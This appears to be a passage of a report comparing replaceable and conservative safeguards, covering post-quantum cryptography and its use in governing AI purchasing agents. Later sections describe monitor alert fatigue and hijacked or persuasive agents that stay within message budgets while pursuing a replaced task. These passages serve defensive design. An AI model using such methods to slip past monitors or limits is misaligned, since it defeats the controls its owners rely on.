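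The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with X25519, which uses a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, X25519 adds less protection than users expect, and the connection's security increasingly depends on ML-KEM's structured lattice alone. Signatures have a stronger fallback in SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, but its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA and 64 for an elliptic curve.

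Within about twenty years, the US government has advised people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then away from elliptic curves, and then to structured lattices. Each piece of advice was reasonable given what the government knew at the time. A signing chip that the pump manufacturer buys in 2027 to meet the new deadlines could still be in service when the advice changes again.

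## The case for making every safeguard replaceable

Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses behind December's warnings "have always existed". Generations of cryptographers had missed them. People who want every safeguard to be replaceable regard this as normal. They argue that any safeguard may fail and nobody can predict which one will, so designers should focus on being able to replace whichever one does.

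The view is much older than the AI results. Housley (2015) wrote in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696) that "Cryptographic algorithms age; they become weaker with time." Attacks are certain to improve, but nobody knows when or by how much, so a designer must assume that every algorithm will eventually become obsolete. The document is official advice from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) added in NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* that the move to post-quantum algorithms "will certainly not be the last transition required". Housley is one of those colleagues, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it seems. But CIRG, after reading the lattice papers, also asked for systems whose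 schemes people can replace quickly.

All of them are asking for algorithm agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. The best argument for spending money on agility is that it helps whichever algorithm fails. Strengthening one algorithm helps only if that algorithm would otherwise have failed, and in early 2022 a careful company might well have picked SIKE. Agility also helps with routine problems. INFORMS's *The Cryptographic Reckoning* (2026), an opinion article from a society of operations researchers, points out that expired certificates have already taken down payment systems and hospital portals. A company that can replace every certificate in a day is at little risk of such outages.

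### Finding the algorithm, labelling it and hiding it

The work starts with an inventory that records each cryptographic algorithm's purpose, location and key length, and who is responsible for it. Web servers are easy to cover, but the same algorithms are also in backup software, door controllers and suppliers' products, often inside a library that another library uses. Barker and colleagues suggest that suppliers provide machine-readable lists of the cryptographic components in their products. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to base their migration on comprehensive asset management. Few people who have run a large network would dispute the claim in an INFORMS article, made without figures, that organisations routinely find out only after an incident that their inventory is incomplete.

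Every key, certificate and message needs a label that names its algorithm. Without one, a recipient can only infer the algorithm from the protocol version, and changing the algorithm means getting a new version through a standards body. Housley calls the label a minimal step towards agility.

Labels can also create vulnerabilities. In 2015 the security researcher Tim McLean reported that several software libraries for signed tokens, the kind of permit the purchasing agent carries, relied on the token's own label to choose how to check it. An attacker could write "none" in the label and leave out the signature, and the library would accept the token. To prevent this, the verifier can keep its own list of acceptable algorithms and reject everything else.

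The third component is an interface between applications and cryptography. The purchasing agent's software should call a library to sign an order without naming an algorithm, and the library should look up the current algorithm in a policy that an administrator controls. The administrator can then change the algorithm for every application at once. Barker and colleagues note that the policy can treat old and new data differently. For example, it might prohibit encrypting new data with Triple DES, a cipher from the 1990s that NIST has withdrawn, but still allow old files to be decrypted.

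In practice, the interface never hides everything. A programmer who knows that signatures are 64 bytes long will sooner or later reserve 64 bytes for one, which is far too little for ML-DSA. Many operating systems also have a list of algorithms that is fixed when the manufacturer builds the kernel, and nobody can add one later.

### Negotiation and downgrade attacks

Two parties that support different sets of algorithms need a way to agree on one. In TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one. This lets a new algorithm spread gradually, since each pair of machines starts using it as soon as both support it.

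It also gives an attacker something to tamper with. In a downgrade attack, someone between the two parties alters their opening messages so that they settle on a weak algorithm that neither would have preferred. Researchers published two famous examples in 2015, FREAK and Logjam. US export rules in the 1990s limited software sold abroad to short keys. The rules ended, but many servers still supported the short keys for anyone who asked. An attacker could ask on the browser's behalf, break the short key and read the traffic. FREAK did this with RSA and Logjam with Diffie–Hellman.

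TLS did check for tampering. At the end of the negotiation, both sides compared a fingerprint of all the messages they had seen. But they protected the fingerprint with a secret from the key exchange that the attacker had just weakened, so an attacker who broke the exchange fast enough could also forge the fingerprint. Housley warns more generally that a flaw in the algorithm that protects the negotiation lets an attacker influence the choice of all the other algorithms.

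Protocol designers have largely accepted the objection that offering a choice of algorithms creates a weakness. Earlier versions of TLS had accumulated more than 300 registered combinations of algorithms. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, dropped them all and started with five new ones. The server now signs the opening messages, so an attacker who alters them would have to forge a signature before the connection starts.

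WireGuard, a program for private network connections that Jason Donenfeld designed, goes further by having no negotiation. Every copy uses the same few algorithms, so an attacker can't force a downgrade to weaker ones and an administrator can't configure them wrongly. Housley had described the drawback of such a design two years before Donenfeld presented WireGuard. When one of the algorithms fails, someone has to write a new version of the protocol and get everyone to install it. The first Wi-Fi standard had this problem when its only encryption method turned out to be weak. Replacing that method took a very large effort because the designers had tied so many other details to it.

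WireGuard's users may soon find out how disruptive this is, because its key exchange uses Curve25519, one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects are broken. As a stopgap, WireGuard lets two parties mix in an extra secret key that they have exchanged by other means. TLS 1.3 has been easier to update so far because it keeps the choice of key exchange separate from the rest of the protocol. Web companies could therefore add ML-KEM under a new label without a new version of TLS.

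Which of the two models is better depends on whether one party controls both ends. The pump manufacturer could run WireGuard between its own agents and update all of them over a weekend. It can't do that with its suppliers, so it needs a short, protected list of options for dealing with them.

### A second algorithm that people actually use

Switching is much faster if the replacement is already in place. Housley recommends that a protocol require two independent sets of algorithms, so that the second is already deployed everywhere when the first fails. The two have to differ enough that one advance doesn't defeat both. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Valsorda's full list of suspect curves, which includes both P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, a popular alternative for signatures. A company that kept Ed25519 in reserve in case P-256 failed may therefore find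 that its backup is unsafe too. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA make a better pair, because ML-DSA relies on lattices and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

A reserve that nobody uses tends to stop working. Programmers don't notice bugs in code that never runs, and other equipment comes to depend on the reserve never being used. This happened with TLS. The standard had always told servers how to respond to a newer version number, but for years there was no newer version, and when the designers of TLS 1.3 tried theirs, some equipment dropped the connection. They had to make TLS 1.3 announce itself as version 1.2 and put the real number in a less conspicuous field. Google's engineers then made Chrome include random, meaningless labels in its list of algorithms. A server that can't handle unfamiliar labels now fails on the day someone installs it, when it is still easy to fix.

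A company can do something similar by having 500 of its 10,000 agents sign with the reserve algorithm every day. Housley thought in 2015 that holding several credentials for the same installation was an unacceptable burden on administrators. That burden is smaller now that software can renew certificates automatically.

Companies also need to rehearse the whole switch. INFORMS recommends drills in which an organisation pretends that someone has broken an algorithm and measures how long it takes to replace it. According to the article, most organisations learn from their first drill that replacement takes far longer than they had planned.

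The last step is removing the old algorithm, which Housley calls very difficult. Server administrators worry that some users will no longer be able to connect. Barker and colleagues recall that browsers kept supporting RC4, a flawed cipher, until the engineer Andrei Popov campaigned against it. Housley wants developers to measure which algorithms people still use and delete the rest.

For signatures, nearly all of the protection comes from no longer accepting the old algorithm, because a forger can choose which accepted algorithm to attack. As long as a supplier accepts both P-256 and ML-DSA, anyone who can break P-256 can forge the manufacturer's orders, even if all of the manufacturer's agents now sign with ML-DSA.

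### Replacing the signatures of 10,000 agents

Suppose the pump manufacturer has grown and now runs 10,000 agents. Each signs its orders with a P-256 key, under a certificate from the company's own certificate authority, and 600 suppliers check the signatures. The company decides to move everything to ML-DSA. These are the places that have to change:

| Place | What has to change | What may get in the way |
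|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A new root key, and software that issues ML-DSA certificates | The locked-down device that holds the root key may not support ML-DSA |
| Agents | A new key pair and certificate for each | Some agents keep their keys in a chip that supports only older algorithms |
| Registry | Two keys per agent during the changeover, each with a label | Database fields that allow one short key |
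| Authorisation server | Permits signed with ML-DSA | Size limits on web requests |
| Verifiers | The new root key, code that checks ML-DSA, and a rule about when to refuse P-256 | Most of them belong to suppliers |
| Revocation | Notices signed under the new root | Software that still trusts notices signed under the old one |
| Stored logs and orders | New proof that the old records are genuine | The company has to create it before anyone can forge P-256 signatures |
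| Devices | Warehouse controllers that obey signed commands from agents | Some have no way to receive updates |

The order of the changes matters. An agent that signs with ML-DSA before its suppliers can check ML-DSA will have its orders rejected. So the company has to work from the receiving end:

1. It creates the new root key and gives it to every verifier, along with the code to check ML-DSA. Nothing else changes yet.
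2. It issues each agent a second certificate under the new root. If certificates last 30 days and renew automatically, this takes a month, at about 333 agents a day.
3. The agents start signing with ML-DSA wherever the other party supports it.
4. Each verifier stops accepting P-256 from the manufacturer, and the company retires the old root.

Barker and colleagues see a practical advantage in keeping two separate roots like this. Once nobody needs the old one, the company just stops issuing certificates under it.

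Size is likely to cause the first surprises. Suppose an agent sends its order with its own certificate and the issuing office's certificate. Together they contain three signatures and two public keys, which take up 320 bytes with P-256 and 9,884 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. Some systems put all this in the header of a web request, where the ML-DSA version becomes more than 13,000 characters of text. Many web servers reject any header longer than about 8,000 characters by default.

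The suppliers will take the longest to upgrade. If 98 per cent of them have done so by the deadline, 12 still can't check an ML-DSA signature. The company can stop dealing with those 12, or it can keep sending them P-256 signatures and ask them to confirm every order by telephone. The second option is reasonable as long as the other 588 refuse P-256. A forger could then fool only the 12, and the telephone call gives them a second check.

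Stored orders pose a different problem, because the manufacturer may need to prove in 2032 what an agent ordered in 2026. By then, P-256 signatures might be so easy to forge that anyone could have created a supposedly old order the week before. To avoid this, the manufacturer can combine the fingerprints of all its old records in a Merkle tree, sign the result with ML-DSA and leave a dated copy with an outsider. The dated copy shows that the records existed while P-256 signatures were still hard to forge. Barker and colleagues require a mechanism of this kind for documents that are already signed, but don't specify one. The program that reads the archive must still be able to check P-256 signatures, and no other program should be able to.

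### The update channel

Making safeguards replaceable only works if the company can send new code and new root keys to every machine that checks a signature. Critics of replaceability point out that this makes the update channel the most valuable target in the system. An attacker who controls it can make every verifier trust the attacker's key without breaking any algorithm.

Attackers have used software updates to spread malicious code. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, an espionage program, had spread inside networks disguised as a Windows update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had known to be weak since 2004 but that Microsoft still used in one forgotten licensing service. In 2019 attackers got into the network of the software company SolarWinds, and in early 2020 they hid their code in a genuine, properly signed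 update, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

Giving up updates would be worse than keeping the update channel, since implementation flaws are far more common than broken algorithms and also need fixing. But the channel is still a risk, which the company can reduce in several ways. It can require three people with separate keys to approve each update, publish every update's fingerprint in a log that outsiders can inspect, and install each update on a few machines first. It can sign updates with a hash-based scheme such as SLH-DSA, whose large signatures hardly matter when a machine checks one a month. It should also prevent any agent from approving changes to the software that checks agents.

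Most of these precautions slow down the channel, which is meant to be fast. A company that needs three signatures and a week of trials can't replace a broken algorithm overnight. It could keep a faster procedure for emergencies, but attackers would then try to cause or fake one. The best compromise seems to be a narrow emergency procedure that lets one person switch all machines to a reserve algorithm that is already installed, or switch an algorithm off, but not add new code or keys.

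### Keys fixed in chips

Some safeguards can't be changed. When a computer starts, the first program it runs checks the signature on the next one, so that nobody can substitute a modified operating system. That first program and its public key are often built into the chip. People use them as a root of trust because nobody, including an intruder, can alter them. Barker and colleagues conclude that the signature scheme in such a chip has to remain secure for the life of the device.

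The problem extends beyond start-up code. Housley notes that many small devices can't be updated at all. He adds that fast equipment in data centres may do its cryptography in special chips, so changing the algorithm means replacing a circuit board. Equipment that affects health or safety often needs recertification after every change.

Several designs partly solve this problem. The device maker can put the keys in a removable card, as mobile phones do. Engineers can reconfigure chips called FPGAs after installation. For old equipment, Barker and colleagues describe a gateway, a separate machine that sits in front of the device and protects its traffic with modern cryptography. This would suit the warehouse controllers, although an intruder who gets behind the gateway faces only the old algorithm. A chip designer can also store two public keys for two different algorithms, with a fuse that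 permanently disables one of them. This allows only one replacement, which the designer has to choose years in advance.

Where none of these is possible, Barker and colleagues advise using the most conservative version of each algorithm from the start. This is sensible, but it gives up replaceability for the part of the system that all the others depend on. The NSA's December advisory is similarly pragmatic. Otto reports that it stresses replaceability as much as strength and tells organisations to triage equipment they can't patch.

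### Monitors, test suites and legal thresholds

Housley and Barker's group wrote about cryptographic algorithms. Most of the safeguards that govern agents aren't cryptographic, but they also go out of date. Much of the same discipline applies, but replacing these safeguards takes more judgement.

One such safeguard is a monitoring model, an AI system that reads what the purchasing agents do and flags suspicious actions for a person to review. The label is easy to copy, because every log entry can record which version of the monitor approved an action. People who discover a flaw in version 3 can then find everything it approved and check it again. An interface is also straightforward, since any monitor can take in a description of an action and return a score.

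Two monitors will often disagree about the same action, whereas two correct implementations of ML-DSA always agree on whether a signature is valid. If the agents take 50,000 actions a day, an old monitor that flags one in 1,000 gives the reviewers 50 cases a day, and a new one that flags one in 200 gives them 250. The new monitor may be much better at catching fraud and still make things worse if the extra cases lead the reviewers to click "allow" by reflex. The company therefore needs to run both monitors together for a while, compare their decisions and adjust the new one's cut-off before relying on it.

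On the other hand, removing the old version is less urgent for monitors than for signature algorithms. A supplier who accepts either of two signatures is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, but a company can require an action to pass both monitors. The old monitor then uses some computing and raises some false alarms, but it can only add protection. It adds less if both monitors miss the same things, which is likely if they come from the same underlying model.

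Test suites stop being useful when their questions leak into training data, or when agents become so capable that they all score near the maximum and the results no longer distinguish them. A developer who expects this will keep a reserve of unpublished tests and will run the old and new suites on the same agents so that people can compare scores across the change. Decisions that relied on the old suite, like documents signed with an old algorithm, may need to be revisited. If the suite turns out to have missed a dangerous ability, the developer has to test the agents it has already released as well as the next one.

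Laws are the slowest safeguards to change. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers get more capability from the same amount of computing every year, so if the threshold stays fixed, increasingly capable models will fall below it. The Act therefore lets the European Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Passing the Act itself took more than three years. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, is less flexible. A state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

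The European arrangement resembles one that Housley recommends for protocols. The main standard refers to a separate document that lists the required algorithms, so the IETF can revise the list without reopening the standard. Similarly, legislators can write the duty into the law and put the number in an annex.

If officials can change a threshold quickly, lobbyists can get it changed quickly too, and they would usually want it raised. This is a political version of the downgrade attack. Legislators could let the regulator tighten a threshold on its own but require a full vote to loosen it. A mistaken tightening would then be slow to undo, and small developers would bear much of the burden. Given how long ordinary legislation takes, such mistakes still look less harmful than a threshold that no longer covers the models it was meant for.

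### When a switch is possible

Replaceability works only if there is something better to switch to and enough time to install it.

For signatures, the first condition holds today, since organisations can switch between ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Key exchange has fewer options. If someone broke ML-KEM, organisations would have to fall back on HQC, which few products support, or return to the elliptic curves they are now trying to leave. CIRG therefore combined its advice on agile systems with a call for more standards of different designs, because being able to swap algorithms adds no safety when there is only one good algorithm.

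The time a switch takes depends on the slowest part that people still rely on. The manufacturer's agents could change in a month, but its suppliers might need a year and a half, and a warehouse controller may stay in use for ten years. Automating the agents' certificates further would therefore gain the company almost nothing. It would do better to press its suppliers to move faster and to stop the controllers from opening a loading gate on the basis of an old signature alone.

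If an algorithm fails with no replacement ready, somebody has to decide whether to keep using it. For the worst case, Housley advises refusing the broken algorithm at once, even though some parties will lose their connection. The manufacturer can prepare for that by deciding beforehand which purchases would stop and which its staff would place by telephone. A switching procedure only helps if someone knows that the algorithm has failed, so it doesn't protect against an adversary who has broken P-256 and told nobody.

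## The case for building now against much stronger adversaries

The pump manufacturer has rehearsed switching away from P-256, but that won't help while an adversary who can forge the signatures keeps that ability secret. Because of cases like this, some designers assume a much stronger adversary from the start. They agree that replacing safeguards is useful, but argue that it will come too late for some parts of a system, such as the key inside a chip or a message that somebody has already recorded.

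*Quantum-Secure-by-Construction (QSC)* (Bishwas, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Companies intend many agents to run for years, with lasting memories and partners in several countries, so changing their cryptography later can disrupt their work, break compliance guarantees and give attackers new openings. Bishwas and colleagues therefore want to build in resistance to quantum attack from the start. They don't reject replaceable cryptography, since their own system chooses the protection for each connection while it runs.

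Building early is also cheaper. A chip designer who reserves room for a longer key in 2027 gives up a little memory. Once the chip is inside 5,000 warehouse controllers, making the same change may mean replacing all of them.

### Larger margins and older assumptions

The simplest precaution is a larger key. Moving from the smallest version of ML-KEM to the largest raises the public key from 800 bytes to 1,568, which most systems can handle. A margin like this protects against small advances in attacks. The speed-up Claude found for attacking seven-round AES, at most a factor of 800, removes less than 10 bits of security, while AES-256 keys are 128 bits longer than AES-128 keys. But no usable key length would have protected SIKE. Extra length works best for ciphers and hash functions, which have mostly weakened in small steps.

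Designers can also make a system depend on fewer unproved assumptions. Leslie Lamport showed in 1979 how to sign messages using only a hash function. To sign a single yes-or-no answer, the manufacturer picks two random numbers, one for yes and one for no, and publishes the hash of each. To answer yes, it reveals the first number, which anyone can check against the published hash. A forger who wants to answer no has to recover the second number from its hash. Signing the 256-bit hash of an order takes 256 such pairs.

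Each set of pairs works only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secret numbers. Ralph Merkle solved this by preparing many one-time keys and combining them in a Merkle tree, so that one short public key covers them all. XMSS, a modern scheme of this type, still requires the signer to track which one-time keys it has used. A company that restores its signing server from a backup may reuse some of them, which can let an attacker forge signatures. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its smallest signature is about three times as large as a typical XMSS one.

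There is a good theoretical reason to trust hash-based signatures. Any secure signature scheme requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and John Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions are also enough to build a secure scheme. If one-way functions turned out not to exist, lattice and elliptic-curve signatures would be insecure too. A particular hash function can still fail, but some of its uses may remain safe. Researchers learned in 2004 how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash, but nobody has published a practical way to recover an unknown input from its MD5 hash.

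In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that the usual methods can't build a secure key exchange from one-way functions alone, so designers have to accept another assumption. A cautious choice is to assume that problems on unstructured lattices are hard. CIRG regards Anthropic's November results as meaningful evidence that these problems resist quantum computers. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, has for years recommended FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, and Classic McEliece, which descends from a 1978 scheme. McEliece's public keys exceed 260,000 bytes, which is far too large to send with every connection, though a manufacturer could install one in a controller at the factory.

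### Two algorithms at once

A designer who can't decide which assumption to trust can rely on two. Suppose the purchasing agent and the sales agent agree on one secret, K₁, with the elliptic-curve method X25519 and another, K₂, with ML-KEM. They then calculate the key for their conversation as

K = H(K₁ ‖ K₂ ‖ T)

where H is a hash function, the bars mean "joined end to end", and T is a record of the messages they exchanged. An attacker who breaks X25519 learns K₁ but not the 256 bits of K₂. Without K₂ the attacker can't compute K, and a good hash function gives an output that looks random to anyone missing part of the input. The argument works equally well if ML-KEM breaks and X25519 holds. Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs (2026), in *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms*, describe general constructions with strong security "as long as either of the underlying algorithms are secure".

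NIST's *SP 800-227* (2025) cautions that a combined scheme keeps the security of its parts only if the method of combining them is sound. If the formula left out T, an attacker who had broken one algorithm might alter that algorithm's part of an old exchange without changing the resulting key. The recipient would treat the altered copy as a new conversation, and its responses could give away information about the old key. With T included, any change to the messages produces a different key. TLS hybrids join the two secrets without T. Bas Westerbaan, a cryptographer at Cloudflare, explained in a reply to Damodaran (2026), in *TLS1.3 hybrid implementation*, that this is safe because TLS 1.3 later hashes the whole exchange into the final secret.

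Hybrid key exchange has already protected people from a bad choice of algorithm. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a combination of X25519 and SIKE on real web connections. Researchers broke SIKE three years later, but anyone who had recorded those connections would still have had to break X25519 to read them. If the companies had used SIKE alone, an ordinary computer could have decrypted the recordings.

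Combining two schemes helps only if one discovery is unlikely to break both. The standard by Stebila (2026) defines three hybrids for TLS, each pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. Once someone builds a large quantum computer, all three will depend on ML-KEM alone. A combination of ML-KEM and FrodoKEM would still have two working parts, though both are lattice schemes, and HQC would add a different kind of mathematics. For signatures, Ryan notes that FN-DSA, another NIST scheme, uses structured lattices as ML-DSA does, so combining the two would add little protection.

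### Protection that no computer can break

Some methods are secure without assuming that any problem is hard to compute. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret among several people so that a few of them together can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three directors should be able to recover it. The company picks a random number, say 3, and takes the line y = 7 + 3x, keeping only remainders after division by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the line gives 10, 2 and 5, and each director receives one of these points. Any two directors can use their points to work out the line, whose value at x = 0 is the secret, 7. A single director has only one point, and for each number from 0 to 10 there is a line through that point with that value at x = 0. All of these lines are equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help a single director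 narrow down the secret.

The manufacturer could split its certificate authority's key this way, so that an intruder would need shares from two directors. However, secret sharing protects a key only from theft, and an attacker who can calculate a P-256 private key from the public key does not need the shares.

Random codes offer more complete protection. At the factory, the manufacturer could store 1,000 secret 16-byte codes in a warehouse controller and let each one open the loading gate once. The list would take 16,000 bytes, and even an attacker with unlimited computing power could only guess. But anyone who copied the list could open the gate, and someone would have to deliver new codes when the old ones ran out. This is manageable for one gate, but 600 suppliers and 10,000 agents would require up to six million separate lists. Public-key cryptography was invented to avoid this burden.

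Bishwas and colleagues also want to use quantum key distribution where it is available. Two parties agree on a key by sending each other single particles of light, and an eavesdropper unavoidably disturbs some of the particles. The UK's NCSC does not endorse the method for government or military use because it needs special equipment and the parties still have to authenticate each other by other means. An agent that runs in a rented data centre can rarely use it.

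### From SAGA to MAGIQ

MAGIQ, a governance system published by Avizheh and colleagues in May 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to build agent infrastructure on conservative cryptography. It grew out of *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a central service, called the provider, that keeps a register of users and their agents. Each user writes a contact policy for each agent. For example, a supplier's policy might allow any purchasing agent from a certain manufacturer ten one-time keys for contacting the supplier's sales agent.

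In SAGA, the purchasing agent fetches one of these keys from the provider, and the two agents use it in a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The sales agent then issues a token that expires at a set time and covers a set number of requests. From then on the agents communicate directly. An intruder who takes over the purchasing agent can misuse the current token until it runs out, but the supplier can block new tokens by changing its policy. All of this depends on Diffie–Hellman, and the version that Avizheh and colleagues tested uses Curve25519, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects.

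MAGIQ keeps the provider but assumes a stronger attacker. This attacker has a quantum computer and controls the whole network, so it can read, delay, delete and insert messages wherever the cryptography doesn't prevent it. It also controls every corrupted agent, and can pass keys between them and copy them. The users and their agents have only ordinary computers. MAGIQ doesn't cover attacks that only flood the network with traffic.

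A user can set four kinds of limit:

- which agents may contact the user's agent, and which it may contact
- how many sessions it may hold with each of them
- how many messages it may send in a session
- how long it may remain active

When two agents have different limits, the lower one applies. If the manufacturer allows its agent three messages and the supplier allows five, the purchasing agent can send three. The provider enforces the contact list and the number of sessions when an agent asks for another agent's details. The agents enforce the time limit by reading a shared clock. MAGIQ uses a hash chain for the message limit, a technique Ronald Rivest and Shamir used in 1996 for very small payments.

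### A chain for three messages

The purchasing agent starts with a secret number and hashes it three times. Real chains use SHA-256, but a toy function shows the principle: square the number, add its position in the chain, and keep the remainder after division by 1,009. From a starting number of 50, the agent gets:

| Position | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the secret starting number | 50 |
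| 1 | 50² + 1 = 2,501 | 483 |
| 2 | 483² + 2 = 233,291 | 212 |
| 3 | 212² + 3 = 44,947 | 551 |

The manufacturer's own software, running on protected hardware, signs the last result, 551, together with the limit, 3. The agent then spends the chain backwards:

1. Its opening message carries 551, the signature and 212. The sales agent checks the signature, runs 212 through the function and gets 551.
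2. Its second message, which asks for a price, carries 483. The sales agent runs it through the function and gets 212.
3. Its third message, which orders the bearings, carries 50. The function gives 483.

For a fourth message, the purchasing agent would need a number that the function turns into 50. In the toy version it could try all 1,009 possibilities. With SHA-256 there are about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and even Grover's quantum search would need around 2¹²⁸ steps.

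A dishonest agent might try to secretly prepare a longer chain so that it already knows a fourth number. The signed limit prevents this because the sales agent counts down from 3 and stops at zero. At the end, the sales agent also checks that 50 is the starting number a fixed formula gives for this session. The published formula uses only the session number, the agents' names and a counter, all of which both agents know. A working version has to add a secret key, or the sales agent could calculate the whole chain itself.

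Real chains also mix the session number and the other agent's name into every step, so the purchasing agent can't use the same chain with two suppliers. For a task that involves five suppliers, the agent makes at least five chains and sends their last results to the manufacturer's software, which combines them in a Merkle tree, signs the root, and returns the tree and signed root to the agent. Each supplier can then check its own chain without knowing about the others. If the agent can't tell in advance which suppliers it will need, the manufacturer gives it a batch of one-time signing keys, each of which can authorise one more chain.

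### What the stronger cryptography costs

Avizheh and colleagues compared the two systems on one powerful workstation, with realistic delays for agents in Europe and Asia and a provider in the western United States.

| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| User's work to register an agent | 0.015 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Provider's work per session | 1.46 milliseconds | 2.96 milliseconds |
| Data to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
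| Data per request afterwards | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Added delay per task | 0.165 seconds | 0.176 seconds |

The delay is tiny compared with the 7 to 30 seconds that current language models needed for the test tasks. Sending a message within a session takes even less computation than in SAGA, because the agent only has to reveal a number and compute a keyed fingerprint. The data needed to set up a session grows about 42-fold, mainly because of post-quantum certificates and signatures. At 50,000 sessions a day, that is about 4.4 gigabytes, which would have little effect on an office network but might matter for a controller on a slow radio link.

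Registration takes 36 seconds because XMSS prepares all its one-time keys in advance, 65,536 of them in the tested version. The user's software signs at least one chain per session, so a company with 10,000 agents that each open one session a day would use up these keys in less than a week and have to replace its main signing key. A larger tree of one-time keys would last longer but take longer to prepare. Weekly replacement is more a practical nuisance than a flaw, but it loses some of the simplicity that makes hash-based signatures attractive.

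### What the proof covers

MAGIQ has a security proof in the universal composability framework, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. The proof compares MAGIQ's protocol with an ideal version in which a perfectly honest referee carries and counts every message and ends the session at the limit. A procedure called a simulator translates anything an attacker does in the real protocol into something an attacker could also do in the ideal version. If no outside observer can tell the two versions apart, the protocol is as secure as the referee. The observer may run any other protocols at the same time, so the guarantee should hold when agents have many conversations at once.

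The referee enforces exactly the rules in its definition. The proof assumes that users and the certificate authority are trustworthy, that the provider follows the protocol even if it is curious about the traffic, and that the clock is right. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, whereas a poisoned document would take over the purchasing agent in the middle of a session. The proof for tasks with several suppliers covers only one step, so it leaves out a supplier's agent that passes part of the work to another agent.

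Each session also needs at least one honest agent. If an attacker controls both the purchasing agent and the sales agent, neither will refuse a fourth message. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* that SAGA lost nearly all its speed when fully protected against a dishonest provider, while monitoring the provider added little overhead.

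Some of the gaps are cryptographic. The proof treats hash functions as perfectly random and keeps a list of the inputs an attacker has tried. This fits an attacker with an ordinary computer better than one with a quantum computer, who can try many inputs in superposition. Avizheh and colleagues also leave for future work a proof that past sessions stay secret if someone steals an agent's long-term keys. Beneath the hash chains, the agents communicate over a channel that uses X25519 with ML-KEM to establish keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Someone who could forge ML-DSA signatures could sit between the two agents, learn the session key and rewrite the order for bearings. The forger still couldn't add a fourth message, because the count depends only on hash functions.

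MAGIQ is also supposed to let anyone verify which agent sent a message, but the published protocol doesn't seem to let them verify who wrote its contents. After the opening message, the purchasing agent protects each request with a keyed fingerprint, and both agents hold the key. The sales agent could therefore change "400 bearings" to "4,000 bearings", attach the number it received and compute a valid fingerprint, and a court couldn't tell which version was genuine. The manufacturer should keep signing each order separately, as it did before.

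MAGIQ counts messages but doesn't judge their content. This is its most important limitation, and it is unrelated to the cryptography. If an attacker takes over an agent that coordinates several others, the formal model allows the attacker to replace the agent's task, as long as the agent stays within its budget. A clumsy agent might waste its three messages on a misunderstanding about delivery dates, while a much more capable one might use them to talk the supplier's agent into a bad contract, or pack fifty orders into a single message. The chain would be unbroken, but the limit would restrain the agent less than its owner intended. A company can shrink the budget as agents improve, but eventually the agent will have too few messages to do its job.

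### Proofs about the AI system itself

Some researchers want proofs that cover what agents do as well as how often they act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes an approach with three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the system's actions satisfy the specification.

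For the pump manufacturer, the specification might be that its agents never commit more than €50,000 a week in total. No one can currently prove this about a language model with billions of parameters. The company could instead send all orders through a gateway, a small program that adds up the week's orders and refuses any that would take the total over €50,000. A proof about the gateway covers every possible sequence of orders, so the company doesn't have to predict how a more capable agent would try to get round the weekly limit. This is the strongest argument for proof as a defence against future AI. The gateway would also have stopped the series of €9,900 orders that each stayed within the agent's limit.

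Critics reply that the specification may leave out what matters. Researchers had proved the security of the handshake in the Wi-Fi standard WPA2, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef found a way to make devices reinstall an old key and reuse values that should have been used only once. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the proof didn't cover when a device installs its key. The gateway has similar gaps. It can't determine whether a €3,000 "consulting fee" is a bribe, and nobody has defined a bribe precisely enough to prove anything about it.

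A proof about software can also miss attacks that exploit the hardware. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that the processor worked correctly and didn't cover how long operations took. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks on common processors that read secrets by measuring such timings. Andrew Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to prove strong claims about real harm.

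Supporters of the approach accept that every proof is relative to a model, but answer that the model needn't be exact if it makes cautious allowances for what its makers don't know. A monitor can also compare its predictions with events and switch to a simpler, safer mode when the two disagree. This answer is convincing for the gateway, where the model only has to cover a few accounts and a running total, but much weaker for a specification such as "causes no serious harm", because the monitor can detect surprises only in what the model describes.

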